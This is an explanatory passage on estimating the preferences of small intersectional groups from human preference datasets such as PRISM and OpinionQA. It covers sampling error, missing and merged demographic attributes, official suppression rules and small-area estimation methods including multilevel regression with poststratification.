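# Estimating the values of small intersectional groups from human preference datasets

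## Preference datasets, intersecting identities and the estimation problem

A human preference dataset is a collection of people's ratings, choices or survey answers that developers use to train an AI system or to judge its behaviour. In the most common kind, a person reads a prompt and two responses from a language model, then marks the better one. Developers then tune the model towards the responses people chose, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some datasets also record demographic details about each rater, so researchers can study what women, Muslims or Kenyans prefer. This is much harder for small groups, because a dataset may include only two non-binary Muslims born in the UK, or none.

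The usual training procedure, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, has two steps. Developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives each response a score r. They generally assume that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

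They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The formula has a score for each response but no term for the rater. If two groups disagree, their ratings move the same score in opposite directions, and the group with more ratings in the dataset has more influence on it.

In mathematics and coding, developers can often replace human judgement with an automatic check of the answer. No such check exists for tone, helpfulness or much of what people mean by safety, and Liu and colleagues think these still require human feedback. Human judgements are also used to evaluate models. Raters compare the answers of two finished models, or researchers compare a model's answers with those of survey respondents, as with OpinionQA, a collection of opinion-survey questions.

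### Why developers and researchers want estimates for groups

Xu, Santosh and Plank argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) that building a preference dataset is like running a survey, and that a narrow choice of raters biases the result in the same way. Yet the major public datasets either have one rater per example or merge several ratings into a single label. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two widely used datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples, and error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many judgements come from a handful of people, sometimes the developer's own staff.

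For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank responses to prompts on contested subjects. The company used their rankings to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and focused on preferences that participants shared. It acknowledged that the sample was small and that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias.

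The data from that exercise show how minority preferences can be lost. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants wrote or rated for each prompt, along with a shortened list of up to four compatible, highly rated criteria. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full list, a participant wants the answer to include relevant Islamic context, but the shortened list has no such item. The data don't show whether this was one person's idea or a common wish among Muslims in Senegal, because only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shortened list often reflects the dominant perspectives in their participant pool.

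Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that the choice of raters changes what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, they collected ratings of AI responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. The researchers then tuned models separately on each group's ratings, and those tuned on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Members of the same group still disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44. An estimate for a group therefore describes a spread of opinion and is a poor guide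 to any one member's views.

A model can also predict the average for a population correctly while being wrong about every group in it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on models that reflect disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical example. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second say yes. A model that reverses these figures still correctly predicts 50 per cent for the whole population, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

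How developers should use group estimates is a separate question, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether training should aim at average preferences, the preferences of particular groups, or a compromise between them. But a developer who wants either of the last two needs to know what the groups prefer.

### The share to estimate and its margin of error

How much a developer needs to know depends on the intended behaviour. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims, and illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

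- Covering views means presenting the positions people hold, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, or keeping current access.
- Following a stated perspective means answering faithfully from one standpoint, for instance one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- Matching response frequencies means giving each answer as often as the population gives it, say 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time.

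These aims require quite different evidence. A single sincere respondent can establish that a view exists in a group. It takes more evidence to show that a model follows a demographic group's perspective, because a model that changes its answers when a user mentions that group may only be moving towards a stereotype. Matching frequencies requires the most evidence, since it needs a frequency for every answer.

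That number is the quantity at issue. Write it as P(y | x, g): the share of group g that would give answer y to question x if every member answered. The smallest groups of interest are cells. A cell is the set of people who share one value on each of several attributes, such as Muslim, non-binary and born in the UK. Cells do not overlap, and together they make up the population, so the population's share is a weighted sum of the cells' shares:

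P(y | x) = Σ w(g) × P(y | x, g)

Here w(g) is the fraction of the population that belongs to cell g.

Even a perfect estimate of P(y | x, g) would be an estimate of people's answers, which may not reflect their values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often produce a rating on the spot without holding an opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

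Recording attributes is easier than finding enough people who have them. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between having the metadata to break results down by group and having enough observations to estimate each group's results. PRISM, a set of ratings from 1,500 people with details of each person's background, has the metadata. But sorting those people by ten regions, six religions, three genders and four sexualities would create 720 cells. The average cell would contain about two people, and many would contain fewer because people aren't spread evenly across these categories.

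The obvious way to estimate a cell's share is to take its own respondents and count. Statisticians call this a direct estimate. If n respondents form a simple random sample of the group and a proportion p of them give the answer, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when opinion divides evenly, at p = 0.5:

| Respondents in the group (n) | Margin of error at p = 0.5 |
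|---|---|
| 5 | ±44 percentage points |
| 10 | ±31 percentage points |
| 100 | ±9.8 percentage points |
| 400 | ±4.9 percentage points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. If ten respondents from a group split evenly on a question, the share of the whole group holding either view could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths.

The first row of the table is especially unreliable. The formula treats the possible results as a smooth bell curve, but five people can produce only six results: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. If all five agree, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the whole group were certain to be unanimous. Yet if only 70 per cent of the group agree, a random sample of five will still be unanimous in agreement about one time in six. An exact 95 per cent interval for five out of five runs from 48 to 100 per cent. These calculations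 also assume random sampling, so they do not account for how volunteers differ from everyone else.

Researchers generally set a minimum number of respondents or ask about broader groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) kept a question for a group only if more than 30 members had answered it, and used 13 groups, each defined by a single attribute. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) combined at most two attributes because the data became sparse beyond that. These are sensible precautions, but a minimum of 30 still allows a margin of error of about 18 percentage points and removes the smallest groups from the results.

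A minimum subgroup size also doesn't settle what a poor result means. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a study of language models that predict votes, excluded subgroups of fewer than 30 respondents. Splitting racial groups further by gender, age or education raised the error for the worst-served group from 0.05–0.14 to 0.10–0.23. Much of that increase came from the smaller size of the subgroups, and in some elections a shuffle test indicated that the increase for the split by race and gender was sampling noise. The study may therefore have had too few voters to tell whether the models served these subgroups badly.

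Survey statisticians can also borrow information from similar groups, chiefly through multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP). MRP predicts every cell's answer with a statistical model, then averages the predictions, weighted by population counts. Borrowing is riskier the more a combined group differs from what its separate attributes would suggest.

### Intersectionality and statistical interaction

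The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality for a problem she found in American discrimination law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) describes a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority. The court found no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired white women in the earlier period, and it refused to let the plaintiffs combine claims of sex and race discrimination. Crenshaw argues that looking at one attribute at a time hides what happens to Black women, whose experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". In another case she discusses, the court allowed a Black woman suing Hughes Helicopters to use statistics on Black women only, which left her with too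 small a sample to prove her claim.

Her subject is discrimination, and her account of it is more varied than the word "sum" suggests. Black women, she writes, sometimes meet discrimination much as white women do, sometimes as Black men do, often in both forms together, and sometimes specifically as Black women. An interaction in the statistical sense is something narrower: the part of a cell's value that remains after adding up the separate effects of its attributes. Scholars of intersectionality dispute how well such a quantity captures the theory. The arithmetic, at least, is easy to show. These invented percentages give the share of each group who want a chatbot to offer a direct opinion on a family quarrel:

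| | Men and women | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| Not Muslim | 40% | 50% |
| Muslim | 30% | 65% |

Start from the 40 per cent at top left. Among people who are not Muslim, being non-binary goes with 10 points more, and among men and women, being Muslim goes with 10 points fewer. The additive prediction for non-binary Muslims is therefore 40 + 10 − 10 = 40 per cent. The true figure in the table is 65, so the interaction is 25 points. (Models of yes-or-no answers often add effects on another scale, the logarithm of the odds. On that scale the prediction is 39 per cent, so the size of an interaction depends slightly on how one does the sum.)

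If the true figure had been 40 per cent, the interaction would have been zero. Non-binary Muslims could still face discrimination that neither other Muslims nor other non-binary people face, but it would not show in their answers to this question. An interaction of 25 points, on the other hand, would not prove that discrimination caused it. Crenshaw's argument is a good reason to look for interactions, but we cannot use it to work out how large they are for a particular question about AI.

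Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a share, because the estimate carries the sampling error of all four cells. With 100 respondents in every cell and opinion near an even split, the margin of error on the interaction is almost 20 points. With 400 respondents in each of three cells and only ten non-binary Muslims in the fourth, it is about 32 points, and the 25-point interaction in the table could not be distinguished from zero. Researchers often don't estimate interactions at all. Ali and colleagues fitted a regression with separate terms for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity but none for any combination, so its figure for conservative Black women is a prediction that only adds the separate terms.

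### When an estimate is credible

A sparse cell has too few respondents for its own average to be informative. Any method that goes beyond the direct estimate will produce a number for such a cell, and can usually produce one for an empty cell too. The number is credible if it meets four conditions.

1. The group is defined and countable. Someone must be able to say who belongs to it and how many members the population has. Otherwise there is no share to be right or wrong about, and no weight w(g) for the group in a population total.
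2. The respondents resemble the group. Members who answered must have views like those of members who did not, at least after the researchers adjust for known differences. If English-speaking volunteers from a group think differently from the rest of it, recruiting more of the same volunteers will narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.
3. The stated error holds for this group and not only on average. Suppose a method produces 95 per cent intervals for 1,000 cells, and 950 of them contain the truth. The method has kept its promise overall, yet all 50 failures could fall among the smallest groups. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about models: success on age and on gender separately does not establish success on the two combined.
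4. The estimate could be shown wrong. There must be some feasible observation that would count against it. Researchers might recruit 40 new members of the group, for example, which would expose an error of 30 points though not one of five. Predicting the answers of a large group whose data they have set aside is cheaper, but it tests the method, and the small group may be just where the method fails.

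## How many respondents the datasets have at intersections

Researchers have published demographic tables for several well-known preference datasets. The tables show how few people could share an unusual combination of attributes.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and about how AI should behave. Then 1,396 of them talked with language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100.

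*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose the best of four responses at each turn of a conversation.

Two other datasets consist of survey questions and people's answers, which researchers compare with a model's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which draws on 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center with between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents each. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries. Its 2,556 questions come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey,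 a long-running international study of people's beliefs.

| Dataset | People | Religion | Gender | Sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Described in participants' own words | Male, female, non-binary or own description | Not asked |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | No figures published | Male, female or other | No figures published |
| OpinionQA | 2,524 to 10,221 per poll, all in the United States | 12 options | Sex at birth, male or female | Not among the attributes used |
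| GlobalOpinionQA | National samples | Country averages only | Country averages only | Country averages only |

A cell can be empty because the researchers didn't ask about an attribute, merged the people who have it with people who don't, or sampled nobody who belongs to the cell. Recruiting more respondents helps only in the last case. For example, if nobody recorded sexuality, doubling the sample leaves every cell that depends on sexuality empty.

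### Attributes that researchers did not record

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, command of English and country, but not their sexuality. Researchers therefore can't identify which participants are gay Muslims born in the UK. The earlier split into 720 cells also depends on sexuality, so researchers can't reproduce it from the released data.

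Some earlier projects did ask about sexuality. Kirk and colleagues compiled the demographics of five early projects that trained or tested language models with human feedback. Most published percentages, which convert to roughly these numbers of people:

| Project | People who gave demographic details | Non-binary | Lesbian or gay | Bisexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summarising text (2020) | 21 | 0 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
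| OpenAI, following instructions (2022) | 19 | 1 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless assistant (2022) | 28 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic, provoking harmful answers (2022) | 115 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| DeepMind, the Sparrow chatbot (2022) | 533 | 5 | 27 | 48 |

Twenty-eight people supplied more than 80 per cent of the feedback in Anthropic's assistant project. Two of them, both American, were lesbian or gay, so the project's data on gay people's preferences for an assistant came largely from those two. The instruction-following project had raters from more countries, but only about four each from Bangladesh and the Philippines and one each from seven other countries. DeepMind's pool was much bigger and had enough bisexual raters to support some conclusions about them as a group, but all its members lived in the UK. The comparison has no figures on religion for any of the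 five projects.

About 14 per cent of DeepMind's pool was lesbian, gay or bisexual. If the same were true of PRISM, about 210 of its 1,500 participants would be too, but the data doesn't show which ratings are theirs.

OpinionQA has a similar gap. Santurkar and colleagues grouped respondents by 12 attributes: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, religious attendance, party, income and ideology. For sex, they used a question about sex assigned at birth, with only "male" and "female" as options. A non-binary respondent therefore counts as a man or a woman and has a tiny influence on that group's average.

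Zhang and colleagues published breakdowns of Community Alignment's raters by age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation, but not by religion or sexuality. India had 1,192 raters, more than any other country, but the published figures don't show how many of them were Hindu or Muslim.

This kind of gap is the hardest to fill with statistics. A model can predict the answers of a cell with no respondents if it was trained on other people with each of the cell's attributes, but it cannot learn how gay people's answers differ from a dataset that doesn't identify anyone as gay. Researchers would have to ask respondents about their sexual orientation or bring in another dataset that includes it.

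### Categories that researchers merged

Durmus and colleagues merged the most, because they averaged everyone in a country. For each question, they calculated the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer, out of those who answered the question. They did this for every country with at least one respondent. Such a low minimum does little harm to a national average, since national surveys usually interview hundreds of people or more. In small cells, the same minimum would let one person's answer represent the whole group.

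Durmus and colleagues concede in a footnote that their averages hide a good deal of disagreement within countries. In one of their examples, 42 per cent of Russian respondents said sex between unmarried adults was morally acceptable and about 31 per cent said it was unacceptable. When the researchers told a language model to answer as a Russian would, it gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent and, in a written answer, cited Orthodox Christian morality. That is clearly wrong about Russians as a whole. It might be closer to the truth about devout Orthodox Russians, but a researcher can't check this with GlobalOpinionQA because it has one figure for the whole country. They would need to go back to the original survey, which would help only if it asked about religion.

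Each of OpinionQA's 60 demographic groups shares a single attribute, such as being a Muslim, a woman or a Southerner. A Muslim woman's answers count towards the averages for both Muslims and women. Wu and Bodhwani point out that overlapping groups like these can't be added up as if they were separate parts of a population. The averages also don't reveal what people at an intersection think. If half of all Muslims agree with a statement, half of Muslims are women, and half of all women agree, the share of Muslim women who agree could still be anything from zero to 100 per cent. But Santurkar and colleagues started from individual answers, so anyone with the poll files can combine the attributes themselves.

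In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues merged groups after people had answered. They let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list would suit people all over the world. Participants gave 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. A language model sorted these into categories but made mistakes, such as classifying someone who had written "american" as White. Two of the researchers then checked the results by hand, agreed on 94 per cent of the ethnicity cases and 96 per cent of the religion cases, and discussed the rest.

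Even careful sorting involves choices about who belongs to a group. PRISM generally assigned participants to the religion they mentioned, whether they believed in it or only felt a cultural tie, so its 31 Muslims may include people who don't believe in God. Three participants described their gender in their own words. One complained about the question and added that he was male, and PRISM counted him as male. It filed less clear-cut descriptions under "prefer not to say" to avoid overriding what people had written, but this can put someone with a rarer gender identity in the same category as someone who declined to answer.

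For their statistical analyses, Kirk and colleagues had to merge further. Their "Other" ethnicity includes both Indigenous people and people who are Middle Eastern or Arab. These groups had 8 and 14 members, too few to analyse separately, but there is no reason to expect them to want the same things from a chatbot. The regions have a similar problem:

- The Middle East has 50 participants, and 47 of them (94 per cent) were born in Israel.
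- Northern America outside the United States has 50 participants, all born in Canada.
- Africa has 118 participants, and 91 of them were born in South Africa.

A researcher who compared the "Middle East" with Europe in PRISM would really be comparing Israel with Europe, and anyone who read the result as the view of Arabs or Muslims would be badly misled. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they are "under-powered to test so many sparse combinations" and that less sparse groupings introduce their own biases. They also warn that dividing the participants differently might have produced very different results.

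Because they released the original descriptions of ethnicity and religion, other researchers can undo those mergers and group people differently. Community Alignment allows less regrouping in some countries. France and Italy have little or no official data on ethnicity, so Zhang and colleagues used immigration status in France and nationality in Italy. About a fifth of the French raters are immigrants. In the published tables, a Senegalese Muslim and a Portuguese Catholic living in Paris would both be "immigrant", while the Senegalese Muslim's French-born daughter would be "non immigrant".

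### Cells without respondents

That leaves the cells that researchers could in principle have filled but didn't. PRISM has 31 Muslims and 21 non-binary people, which is about 2.1 and 1.4 per cent of the participants. If being Muslim and being non-binary were independent, meaning that neither made the other more or less likely, the expected number of non-binary Muslims would be

1,500 × (31/1,500) × (21/1,500) = 0.43

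There would be roughly a one in three chance of having any at all. PRISM has 292 participants born in the UK, so the expected number of non-binary Muslims among them is

0.43 × (292/1,500) = 0.08

and the chance of having at least one is about one in twelve.

These are expected numbers, not counts. The released file records gender, religion and country of birth, so anyone can look up the true number. It could well differ from the expected one, because identities are seldom independent. DeepMind's pool of 533 had 48 bisexual people and five non-binary people, which would imply 0.45 people who are both if the two identities were independent. But non-binary people are much more likely than others to describe themselves as bisexual, so the real number was probably higher. For non-binary Muslims, the expected number could be too high or too low. Some people also conceal an identity, so they are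 counted in a cell they don't belong to.

More attributes make the problem worse very quickly, because the number of cells is the product of the numbers of categories. OpinionQA's largest poll had 10,221 respondents, which is a lot by the standards of preference data. Here is what happens as one adds the attributes that Santurkar and colleagues list:

| Attributes combined | Cells | Average respondents per cell |
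|---|---|---|
| Region (4 options) | 4 | 2,555 |
| and sex (2) | 8 | 1,278 |
| and age (4) | 32 | 319 |
| and race (5) | 160 | 64 |
| and religion (12) | 1,920 | 5 |
| and education (6) | 11,520 | 0.9 |
| all 12 attributes | 82,944,000 | 0.0001 |

With six ordinary attributes there are already more cells than people, and rare attributes reduce the number of people per cell even faster. If 1 per cent of adults have an attribute, the largest poll would include about 102 people with it and the smallest about 25. If a second, independent attribute also applied to 1 per cent of adults, about one person in the largest poll would have both.

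PRISM's tables list three genders, six age groups, eight ethnicities, 11 religious categories and ten regions, not counting "prefer not to say". These categories combine into 15,840 cells. PRISM's 1,500 respondents can fill at most 1,500 of them, so more than nine in ten cells must be empty.

Some cells are empty by design. Kirk and colleagues admitted only people who were fluent in English, and they screened for people who lived in the country of their birth, so as not to fill the sample with expatriates. That was a reasonable way to find, say, Chileans in Chile. It also screened out migrants, such as Muslims who were born in Pakistan and live in Britain. (It didn't exclude everyone: 179 participants had in fact moved country, perhaps because their details on Prolific were wrong or out of date.)

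Other intersections are empty because the recruiting website, Prolific, had no eligible workers in them. All 6,584 of its eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but 23 of those countries, including Kenya, have one participant each. Only ten participants were born in Indonesia, Pakistan or Bangladesh, which have some of the largest Muslim populations in the world.

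#### Balancing a sample does not fill its cells

When researchers describe a sample as representative or balanced, they usually mean only that the totals for a few separate attributes are about right. The numbers in groups that combine those attributes can still be wrong. For example, a sample of 50 young women and 50 old men has as many women as men and as many young people as old people, but it contains no young men or old women.

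For PRISM's American and British samples, Prolific matched participants to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but not to the combinations of the three. Kirk and colleagues later used census data to calculate how many people of each combination a sample of 300 should contain, and tried to select that many from their participants. The target for Black women aged 18 to 24 in one sample was 0.83, which is less than one person. Another target required Asian women aged 45 to 54, but there were none among the participants. The final samples had 243 people for the UK and 230 for the United States, and the shares of some groups still differed from the census by up to about seven percentage points.

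They had also removed the non-binary participants before they began, because the census tables they used had no non-binary category. Matching the sample to the census was sensible, but it had the awkward result of making the sample less representative of people the census did not count.

The same thing happened in Community Alignment. Zhang and colleagues selected subsets in each country that were balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, with a total of 2,215 people. The full dataset has about 12 people whose gender is "other": five in the United States, four in Brazil, two in France, one in India and none in Italy. The balanced subsets have about four, all in Brazil.

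Zhang and colleagues report difficulty recruiting even large groups. The firm they hired could usually invite the right mix of people, but many never took part. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. In India, 69 per cent of the raters were men. All raters needed some English, even to judge responses in Hindi or Portuguese, which made it harder to find people with little education. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment for groups the first had missed, but they still warn against treating the balanced subsets as fully representative. A well-funded project that has trouble finding older people in France is unlikely to include many non-binary Muslims unless it specifically recruits them.

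### Respondents who never answered the question

The number of respondents in a group still overstates how much data a dataset has about that group, because an estimate for a question can use only the members who answered it.

In the conversations that make up most of PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts and generally rated responses that nobody else saw. Suppose two non-binary Muslims did take part, and one asked about abortion while the other asked for a recipe. We would learn something about each of them from their scores, but the scores wouldn't be answers to the same question. In the survey before the conversations, all 1,500 participants rated the same statements, such as that it is important for a language model to produce factual responses, so one can at least average the ratings of the 31 Muslims.

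Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave many raters the same prompts, and 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment have at least ten raters each. Ten raters per prompt is useful for measuring disagreement in general, but far too few for studying a small group. The 12 people of "other" gender are a third of one per cent of the raters, so only about one in 30 prompts with ten raters would include any of them. The prompts that the researchers supplied also avoid subjects on which minorities may well have distinctive views, including politics, hate speech, physical health and human rights. The evidence on those subjects comes only from prompts that individual raters came up with.

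In a separate survey, the same researchers had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the same five countries, matched to the national populations on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, so each prompt received about 5,000 answers. A group that makes up 1 per cent of respondents would supply about 50 answers per prompt, and one that makes up 0.1 per cent would supply about five. Even a study ten times the size of PRISM is therefore informative only about groups that make up roughly 1 per cent or more of respondents, and only if it combines all five countries.

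A group can also have many raters who are never offered the response they want. Zhang and colleagues found that responses from 21 language models expressed very similar values. They measured this with two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. When they drew four responses to a prompt from a model, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a response with traditional values.

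They give the example of a user struggling with a loss. One person might want a reply that speaks of faith, and another might prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only pick the least bad, and the data will record a preference for secular consolation. Adding religious raters would not help, because they would face the same choice. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple instruction to generate four responses representing diverse values raised the figure from 15 to 60 per cent. They used this method to create most of the responses in Community Alignment. PRISM's responses came from the older method, so its 31 Muslims may have had few chances to show a preference for a religious answer.

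### When statistical agencies withhold a figure

Official statisticians face the same problem whenever they publish results for a small group, and some have written rules about when to leave a figure out. The US National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency that compiles the country's health data, published standards for proportions in 2017. Under these standards, the agency withholds a percentage in any of the following cases:

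- Fewer than 30 people answered.
- The 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest plausible value, is at least 30 percentage points wide.
- The interval is more than 5 points wide and also wider than 1.3 times the percentage itself. An estimate of 10 per cent, for instance, may have an interval no more than 13 points wide.

The minimum of 30 also applies to the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally precise result. It is often smaller than the number of people who answered, because surveys weight some respondents more than others to make up for under-represented groups. If a few people have most of the weight, 40 respondents may have an effective sample size of only 20.

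Few of the small groups in preference datasets would meet these standards. The table uses exact intervals and takes the hardest case, a yes-or-no question on which the group splits as evenly as possible:

| Group | Respondents | Width of the interval | Would the agency publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender "other", Community Alignment | 12 | 58 points | No |
| Non-binary, PRISM | 21 | 45 points | No |
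| Muslim, PRISM | 31 | 37 points | No |
| Jewish, PRISM | 42 | 32 points | No |
| Born in the Middle East, PRISM | 50 | 29 points | Yes |

A group that divides evenly needs nearly 50 members to meet the agency's standard, more than the minimum of 30. Less divided groups need fewer. If 28 of PRISM's 31 Muslim respondents agreed on a question, the interval would run from about 74 to 98 per cent, and the agency could publish the figure. So the data can show a near-consensus among Muslims as a whole, but not how they split on a question that divides them. Any smaller group within them, such as Muslim women under 25, would fall below the minimum of 30 however its members answered.

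These rules address only precision. The 50 people born in the Middle East, in the last row of the table, pass even though nearly all of them are Israelis and the label suggests a much broader group. The agency also wrote its standards for surveys that choose people at random, whereas PRISM's participants were volunteers.

A study could not practically reach the minimum for a very small cell by recruiting more of the same kind of volunteers. At PRISM's rates, and again assuming the traits are independent, about one participant in 18,000 would be a non-binary Muslim born in the UK, so a study would need more than 530,000 participants to expect 30 of them. Recruiting such people directly would take far fewer participants, but it has its own difficulties.

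Small cells also put people's privacy at risk. PRISM's participants talked to language models about abortion, religion, immigration and their relationships, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that someone might still identify them despite the precautions. The risk is greatest for a person who is alone in a cell, since a few facts may be enough to identify them. The researchers did not balance their sample by gender in some countries, because so few workers were eligible that balancing would have compromised participants' privacy.

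## How multilevel regression with poststratification estimates a small or empty group

The National Center for Health Statistics withholds figures for many small groups. It was also an early user of synthetic estimates, one way of estimating such figures, as Rao and Rao recount in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (2026). A synthetic estimate for a county averages the national rates for each age and sex group, such as the share of women over 65 who have a disability, weighted by how many people in each group live in the county. This works even if nobody in the county took part in the survey. But two counties with the same mix of ages and sexes get the same estimate, even if people in one are much healthier.

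Later methods of small-area estimation, including MRP, start from a prediction of this kind and correct it using the group's own responses. The term "area" reflects the field's origins in geography, but the methods apply to any group, such as non-binary Muslims born in the UK.

### Combining a prediction with a group's own answers

In 1979, the statisticians Fay and Herriot published a model for estimating incomes in American places with fewer than 1,000 people. The Census Bureau went on to use their estimates in a programme that shared federal revenue with local governments. The Fay-Herriot model has two equations:

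θᵢ = zᵢ′β + vᵢ

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

Here θᵢ is the true average in area i. Its first part, zᵢ′β, is what a regression across all the areas predicts from known facts about area i, such as the average income in the surrounding county. Its second part, vᵢ, is the area effect, the difference between the true average and that prediction. In the second equation, the direct estimate yᵢ equals the true average plus a sampling error eᵢ.

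Nobody can observe vᵢ or eᵢ separately, but it is enough to know how large they typically are. Write σᵥ² for the variance of the area effects and ψᵢ for the variance of the sampling error, which is larger in smaller samples. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the direct estimate and the prediction:

estimate = γᵢ yᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) zᵢ′β, where γᵢ = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + ψᵢ)

The pooling weight γᵢ is the weight on the area's own data. As the sample grows, the direct estimate's average squared error, ψᵢ, approaches zero and the pooled estimate approaches the direct estimate, as *Unifying small area estimators based on area-level and unit-level models through calibration* (2024) explains. With very few respondents, the pooled estimate stays close to the prediction. This compromise is called partial pooling. If the model is right, the pooled estimate's average squared error is γᵢψᵢ, which is always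 less than ψᵢ, although the pooled estimate can still be less accurate than the direct estimate for an unusual group.

Researchers can fit a Fay-Herriot model using only each group's average and its sampling variance, without individual answers. According to *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026), it remains one of the most widely used models of its kind. But it works poorly for tiny groups. If all five people sampled from a group say yes, the calculated variance is zero, as is the usual margin of error. The group would then get a pooling weight of 1, and the model would estimate that 100 per cent of the group says yes. Statisticians avoid this by smoothing the variances across areas. Even then, the usual version assumes that sampling errors follow a bell curve, which Rao and Rao warn may not hold in small samples.

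Battese, Harter and Fuller (1988), in *An error-components model for prediction of county crop areas*, started from individual observations instead. They combined a survey with satellite data to estimate how much land in each county was under different crops. Their model is

yᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ′β + vᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is observation j in area i and xᵢⱼ holds the known facts about that observation. The area effect vᵢ is the leftover difference between areas that those facts don't capture, as *A Nested Error Regression Model with High Dimensional Parameter* (2022) puts it. The last term, eᵢⱼ, is the variation between observations in the same area, with variance σₑ². The pooling weight has the same form as before:

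γᵢ = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ² / nᵢ)

All areas share one σₑ², so the model treats five unanimous respondents as five noisy observations rather than as a perfect measurement. The model suits datasets such as PRISM, which release each participant's answers.

### A model for intersecting groups

MRP brought this kind of modelling into opinion research. *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) combined it with poststratification, an older technique in which researchers divide the population into cells, estimate the answers in each, and weight each cell by its size. Poststratification alone needs respondents in every cell, so researchers with empty cells usually merged them or adjusted for one attribute at a time. Gelman and Little could use many more cells because the model estimated the sparse ones. They tried the method on American pre-election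 polls.

Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, applied multilevel regression with poststratification to polls from the 1988 and 1992 presidential elections. They expected its most important use to be estimating what people in each state thought about issues, rather than forecasting elections. Estimating what a group wants from a chatbot is similar to estimating what people in a state think about an issue.

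Suppose 1,500 people say whether they want a chatbot to offer a direct opinion on a family quarrel, and the survey records ten countries, six religions, three genders and four sexualities, which again makes 720 cells. If p is the chance that a member of a cell says yes, a full model would be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + country + religion + gender + sexuality
+ country×religion + country×gender + country×sexuality
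+ religion×gender + religion×sexuality + gender×sexuality
+ cell

Each name on the right stands for a number that depends on the person's category. For a gay, non-binary Muslim born in the UK, the first line adds an overall level μ, a number for the UK, one for Muslims, one for non-binary people and one for gay people. The next two lines adjust for pairs, such as being both Muslim and non-binary. The last term is specific to this exact combination of four attributes.

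#### Why the effects don't add up in percentage points

The left-hand side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds, or logit. A 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80 per cent chance is odds of 4 to 1. Adding an effect to the logit multiplies the odds, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100 per cent.
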